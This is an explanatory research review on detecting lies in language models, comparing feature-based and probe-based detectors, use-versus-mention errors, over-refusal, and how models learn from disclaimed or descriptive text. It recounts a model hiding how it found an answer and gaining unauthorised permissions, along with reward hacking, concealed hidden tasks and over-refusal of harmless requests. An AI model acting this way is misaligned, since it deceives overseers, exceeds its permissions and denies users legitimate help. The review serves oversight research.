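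The labels may have contributed little to the classifier's success. The keywords also included "honest", "truth", "evidence", "witness" and "juggle", so many of the selected features were probably not about deception. The classifier learned from labelled examples which features to count and whether they counted for or against a lie, so it could have detected lies partly from the absence of honesty features. Repeating the test with 1,598 features chosen at random would show how much the labels helped. The result is good evidence that the dictionary contains information about lies, but weak evidence that any feature labelled "deception" means that the model is lying.

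Other language models wrote the answers in DolusChat, and the Llama model under study only processed them as text in the assistant's turn. It may represent lies in text it is given differently from lies it generates itself.

The dense detector responded to more than wording. When Cundy and Gleave made a lie true by changing a few words, the detector's score fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and a Russian translation of the lie still scored above 0.999. But they also got a lie to score only 0.07 by using words like "unfortunately" that are common in the truthful answers.

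### Instructions to lie

In other experiments, the model itself gives the false answer. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models whether simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true. One prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it that it was a dishonest assistant and must answer incorrectly. On simple positive statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% with the honest prompt to 10% with the deceptive one. Mistral 7B was still right 92% of the time with the deceptive prompt.

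The researchers compared Llama's average feature activity under the three prompts, just before it answered. The honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same averages, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but the deceptive prompt gave very different ones, especially between layers 10 and 16. A few features changed almost completely. For example, one in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one in layer 32 almost only under the deceptive prompt.

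However, the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", and the honest prompt contains "honest" and "truthful", so the features could represent the instruction rather than the lie. When told to answer incorrectly, Llama still gave the right answer to 32% of negated statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is not in Japan". If a feature were as active on these correct answers as on the false ones, it would probably be tracking the instruction.

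Another check would be to have the user and the model agree on a code in which "True" means false. The model would give the same answers as when it lied, but it would not deceive anyone.

### Different kinds of lies

A detector for one kind of lie may fail on another. Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained detectors on 1,000 DolusChat examples for *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026) and tested them on four other kinds of lies. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 27B for the dense activity and for a dictionary of 131,072 features. The table gives the AUC of their basic linear detector. The last two columns are for detectors trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using the model's activity on a follow-up question about whether its answer was deceptive.

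| What the model lies about | Dense | Sparse | Dense, same kind | Sparse, same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a question asked for a harmful purpose | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

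Detectors using sparse features did about as well as those using dense activity, but neither did well on unfamiliar kinds of lies. The last two columns show that the activity contained information about most of these lies, but the detectors trained on DolusChat didn't use it.

An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rate truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. In another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the AUC for lies about hazardous knowledge was as low as 0.13. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of such a lie is the reverse of its representation of an ordinary fabrication. A simpler explanation is that a false "I don't know" resembles an honest admission of ignorance. Cundy and Gleave's dense detector gave "Honestly, I'm not sure" a score close to zero, although the assistant in that example knew the answer.

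### Why labels mislead

Deceptive text rarely reveals that it is deceptive, because a successful lie looks like any other statement. Most text that is recognisably about deceit therefore describes it, as when a novel explains that a character lied or a court record sets out a fraud. The same is true of most of the passages a labelling model uses to name features.

Suppose a dictionary's training text has 10,000 passages that describe deception and 100 in which the writer is lying, and a feature responds equally strongly to both. If the labelling model receives 20 of these passages, chosen at random, the chance that none of them is a lie is (10,000 ÷ 10,100)²⁰, or about 82%. The labelling model would therefore probably give the feature the same label as one that responds only to descriptions.

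The opposite mistake is also likely. If a feature responded only to lies, the passages that activated it most strongly might include "I am a Liberal" and "There haven't been any unusual incidents". A labelling model without access to the facts might label the feature "reassuring statements", and a researcher who searched for "deception" would then miss it.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with features for reasoning. They inserted a few words associated with such features into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. The same test would be easy to run on deception features, for instance by inserting "betrayal" into a recipe.

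The dictionary's training text also affects which features it contains. Because the 2024 dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on text without assistant dialogues, a feature that responds only when the assistant lies to a user would not have lowered the training loss. General features for deception might still respond to such a lie.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows that training text affects how well a dictionary captures refusal, which is also mainly something assistants do in conversation. The paper compares two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the same small chat model, one trained on general text and the other on conversations with chatbots. The one trained on conversations gave a simpler and more accurate reconstruction of the direction that makes the model refuse requests. It also had features that were better for steering the model away from refusing.

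Even a feature learned from concealment may respond to only one form of it. Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and hide this. Hoffend had found 43 features that distinguished answers concealing the behaviour from answers confessing to it. The features associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial training, not after the model was trained to exploit the flaws. They may therefore reflect how this model learned to avoid questions, and might not respond in a model that hides something in another way.

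Lies are presumably also rare in ordinary use, so even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that a model gives a million answers and 1,000 of them are lies. Cundy and Gleave's dense detector caught about 91% of lies when they allowed it to flag 1% of truthful answers, and about 68% when they allowed it to flag 0.1%. At those rates, the results would be:

| Truthful answers flagged | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of flagged answers that are lies |
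|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 680 | 999 | 40% |

The stricter setting misses 230 more lies but gives reviewers about 9,000 fewer false alarms. The sparse detector has a lower AUC and would generally do worse.

### Features active during a cover-up

Features named for a wrong sometimes respond when the model commits it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an earlier version of the model that was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search query that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. No worrying features were active as it wrote the query. It then submitted the answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

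The features responded differently to the accident and the cover-up, as one would hope if they represent the act itself. But the model wrote in its reasoning that its answer should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a feature for suspicion as a topic could also have been active.

The other case is a little stronger. The model inserted code into a configuration file to get permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active on the line that triggered the exploit, which is code rather than a description of deceit. However, the model had already called its approach "sneaky". Anthropic examined these two transcripts because they contained cover-ups, so the transcripts don't show how often the same features are active when a model innocently cleans up after itself.

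An active feature for wrongdoing may also be a sign that the model disapproves. Anthropic's researchers steered a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a task where the model had searched for login credentials. Lowering the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Raising it moderately also reduced the search for credentials, because the model refused more often. The researchers think such features represent both a harmful action and a negative view of it. If so, a feature named for a wrong could be most active just before a model refuses to commit it.

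### Whether any internal pattern could settle the question

Some researchers object that better labels wouldn't solve the problem, because deception may not correspond to a particular pattern of activity. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* distinguishes intentional descriptions, such as "the model is deceiving the user," which attribute beliefs and desires to a system, from algorithmic descriptions, which explain how the system works and can include feature values. Researchers who look for a deception feature often assume a "simple correspondence" between the two kinds of description.

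The assumption that a behavior has a single mechanism sometimes holds. For example, a single direction can reliably make a model refuse. But a model might have several mechanisms for deception, or deception might consist in how many simpler processes work together. A chess program can pick the better of two moves through its whole search of possible moves, without any single variable that represents which is better. Looking for the deception feature could repeat the mistake of the visitor in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example, who sees the colleges, libraries and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

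The objection applies most strongly to strategic deception, in which a model chooses what to say because of what it expects others to believe. A model trained always to answer that the sky is green isn't doing this, since it would give the same answer whatever anyone believed. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* suggests studying the simpler capacities that strategic deception requires, such as a model's ability to represent the world, itself and the user's beliefs. Some of these may correspond to recognisable patterns even if deception as a whole does not.

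Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid much of the difficulty by trying to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. They count a model as believing a claim if its context clearly supports the claim, if the model states the claim once the pressure to lie is removed, or if its training required it to learn the claim. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, in nearly all of which the context alone shows whether the assistant's statement is false.

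They then tested a probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal in the same words. One model was telling the truth and the other was lying, and the probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995. This is better evidence than any of the experiments with named features provide, because the text was identical and the probe was trained on other examples. It also suggests that a lie can be detected from a model's activity even if nobody has worked out what deception is. But the probe was a small neural network that read dense activity from several layers and tokens, so the result doesn't show that any single feature represents lying.

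The same method can detect some wrongs that aren't lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and sometimes a hidden second task that the user hadn't requested. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No." If the agent had worked on the hidden task, that answer was false, and a probe for falsehoods could detect it. In one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. A similar question could help detect blackmail, since "No, I haven't threatened anyone" would be false after the model's own threatening email but true after a court report quoting the same threat.

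Narrowing the target also leaves out deception that uses only true statements. If the chief financial officer asks about unusual incidents and the assistant replies that app usage is up 12% this month, the reply may mislead, but it contains no falsehood for the probe to detect.

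## Whether models mistake mention for use when they judge and when they learn

A model's answers can also show whether it distinguishes quoting from asserting. If it reliably judges two texts differently when they differ only in whether the writer makes a claim or rejects it, its activations must encode that difference, though perhaps not in any single feature.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. In *Represented but misread* (2026), two base models, trained only to predict text, called negated statements "False" almost every time. Probes could still read those statements from the models' activity almost perfectly, and fine-tuning corrected the answers.

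### Replies that repeat what they reject

In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues ran what seems to be the first direct test of whether language models can tell use from mention. They used pairs of posts, in which one was hateful or false and the other was a reply arguing against it. On average, the reply repeated a run of about 3.4 words from the original post. In one pair, the reply traces the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes.

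GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake only about 4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo misjudged 8% of the replies to misinformation, but it mistook half of the original false posts for mentions. So these error rates partly reflect which answer a model tends to give when it is unsure.

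The researchers then asked the models to detect hate speech and misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. This doesn't prove that one mistake causes the other, since a confusing reply could be hard to judge in both tasks.

Changing the prompt is a better test. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some worked examples, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and asked it to reason step by step. False alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. Detection of actual hate speech and misinformation also fell slightly, from 80% to 78% and from 92% to 90%. But the prompt included a rule for classifying mentions as well as an explanation of the distinction. GPT-4 may already have recognised some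 of these replies as mentions and only needed the instruction not to flag them.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 10% of the others, even though quotation marks might be expected to help. The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the language is more severe. Few of the replies seem to have had quotation marks, so the figures are rough.

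### Matched pairs and moderation systems

A post and a reply differ in many ways besides use and mention. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote more closely matched pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One sentence says that a woman was called a certain slur, and its partner says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so one that flags every slur would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

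The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. It correctly flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 sentences it should have flagged. Such classifiers work from words and strings of letters, so they can do well by learning that *galat*, "wrong", usually marks a condemnation. They would presumably fail on "There is nothing wrong with calling her that". A high score on these pairs therefore doesn't show that a system keeps track of scope.

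A frontier language model labelled every sentence correctly, but it had seen how the test was designed, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as a ceiling. The model also marked two of the sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. This criticism is fair, because the pairs separate writers who condemn a slur from writers who don't, and someone who only reports one, as in "She was called that", may not be committed to the insult.

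Systems that moderate real platforms have similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial services, found that they flag too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without contempt. Google's service flagged nearly every text in one set about Jewish people, 385 of 400, although half of the set was harmless.

The audit tested the services as they were in 2024, but newer systems still handle reclaimed slurs poorly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general language models and four systems built for moderation, using posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. None of the eight reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Being built for moderation made little difference. The paper argues that definitions in a prompt can't supply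 the judgement of context these cases require.

The prompt explaining use and mention worked for counterspeech, but it wouldn't help with reclaimed slurs, because someone who reclaims a slur uses it sincerely. Judging these posts correctly depends on knowing who is speaking and with what attitude. If a short post doesn't reveal that, no feature could recover it from the text.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

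Somebody who asks how to kill a frozen program uses "kill" in a harmless sense. A model that refuses to answer has reacted to the word rather than the request, which researchers call over-refusal. Recent models have largely stopped making this mistake on the older public tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave those tests to six models and found the tests close to saturated, with few refusals left to measure.

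Less familiar prompts still cause errors, at least in smaller models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They took 20 harmless prompts that one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused and added one unrelated word to the end of each. The ten most alarming words, which included slurs and terms for sexual and violent crimes, raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. When the model refused, it nearly always treated the added word as part of the request.

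The model may have noticed that the word was out of place. In another experiment, with prompts that were less innocent to begin with, Zhang and colleagues asked it in a fresh chat to name the word that somebody had inserted by accident. Even on prompts where it could name the word more than 90% of the time, the word raised refusals by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position.

Ordinary words in a request also affect whether models refuse it. In harmless prompts that the models refused, replacing one suspicious word with a milder synonym cut refusals by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points.

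In Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers found that the change in activity at an alarming word was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted whether the model would refuse. At the last tokens before the reply, different alarming words shifted the activity in much the same direction, and the size of the shift predicted refusals much better. So a feature that is active at the word "bomb" may reveal little about how the model has understood the request, while activity just before the reply may reveal more.

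### Learning from text marked as false

The models in these tests had the text in context while they answered. During training, the text changes the model's weights, and it is no longer in context when someone asks a question. A model could therefore interpret a disclaimer correctly in context and still learn the claim that the disclaimer rejects when trained on the same text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. In some versions, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer warning also pointed out which parts were untrue. When the researchers asked about the documents directly, models easily recognised them as false. Yet the warnings reduced belief in blatant falsehoods,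 such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got similar results with Qwen3-8B. Some of the documents said that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and others described people and things that don't exist, including a dentist and novelists. Disclaimers at the beginning and end said emphatically that none of it was real. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claims as false after training. The last column is for Goggles, a method Penman invented, used on documents without disclaimers.

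| Subject | No disclaimers | Disclaimers | Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| Dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| Various | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The comparison between the first two columns is the important one, because it shows that the disclaimers made no consistent difference. (The 30% for the dentist varied widely between runs.)

A made-up model with two numbers shows how this could happen. Let m be 1 when a text carries a disclaimer and 0 when it doesn't, and let the model's score for the claim be

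s = u + vm

The probability that the model repeats the claim is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Before training, u is −3 and v is 0, so the probability is 5% with or without a disclaimer. Every training document has a disclaimer and goes on to repeat the claim, so training raises u + v. Both numbers contribute equally to the score, so each training step raises them by the same amount. By the time the score has reached 4, u is 0.5 and v is 3.5:

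| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text with a disclaimer | 5% | 98% |
| Question without one | 5% | 62% |

The model could have fitted the documents just as well by raising v alone, and would then have repeated the claim only after a disclaimer. But nothing in the training text favoured that solution. Adding texts that state the true facts without a disclaimer would push u back down. This is only an illustration, because real models have many more ways to represent a disclaimer, but it suggests that the disclaimer has to change what the model should predict.

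One kind of framing did prevent the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats in which an instruction set out the false facts, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the false facts. The researchers think training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Another possible explanation, based on the made-up model, is that the instruction already makes the model repeat the claim, which leaves little to learn, because the size of a training step is proportional to the probability the model still gives to answers that don't match the training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the false story, and the same kind of instruction worked less well on documents than on chats.

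Informal experiments by a LessWrong user, gabeorosan, suggest that the wording of a denial affects whether models believe a document's claim. Stating plainly that the document was false had little effect, but attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who rejected the claim, significantly reduced belief. Models have presumably read many texts in which an expert corrects a mistake, but few that begin by saying that everything below is untrue.

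Penman's Goggles change the training step without changing the text. They are small networks that read the model's activity during training and adjust each update to its weights. Penman trained them so that the updated model would answer as the original model does when told in its prompt that the documents are fictional. The Goggles also worked on subjects they had never been trained on, without measurable harm to the model's general knowledge. But each framing, such as "these documents are fictional", needs its own Goggles, and Penman has tried them on only one fairly small model.

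These results distinguish what a model represents while reading from what it will later assert. A feature for fiction could be correctly active on every document about Sheeran's gold medal, and the model trained on those documents could still state as fact that he won it. A probe for knowing falsehoods, like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues built, might then not flag that statement, because the model would no longer represent the claim as false.

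### Learning from descriptions of behaviour

Models can also learn behaviour from text that only describes it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents that discussed whether Claude engages in reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task) but contained no demonstrations of it. Training the largest model of one series on documents that described Claude as a reward hacker raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training it on documents in which Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate to 3.5%.

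Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the model had learned what the documents claimed and not just their topic. The documents about a well-behaved Claude described good behaviour throughout, whereas a document with a disclaimer rejects a claim briefly and then supports it at length. This difference may explain why the result seems to contradict the experiments with disclaimers. The topic still had some effect, since reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2% even with the documents about good behaviour, some of which discussed maximising reward. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and more realistic training afterwards removed the most harmful effects.

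In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including descriptions of AI behaviour from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in similar situations. Models trained without the synthetic text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about AIs that behave badly raised this to 51%, and documents about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9%.

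The effect of the bad examples was fragile. On questions that no synthetic document covered, the rate of bad actions was 40% with or without them, while the good examples still reduced it to 6%. After the models had been trained as assistants, the one trained on the bad examples chose bad actions less often than the one trained without synthetic text. This is some evidence that a model does not simply copy whatever its training text describes.

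Text that approves of a behaviour can also fail to change what a model learns from doing it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI, then on coding problems that rewarded cheating. The cheating still made the model misaligned more broadly.

But a frame around the behaviour itself can have a large effect. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recounts that presenting the same code as teaching material prevents this, although the model still writes insecure code about as often. When the researchers told a model trained this way "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", some of the broader misbehaviour returned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise found that common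 remedies can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. In these cases the model learned the frame, but as a cue for when to misbehave.
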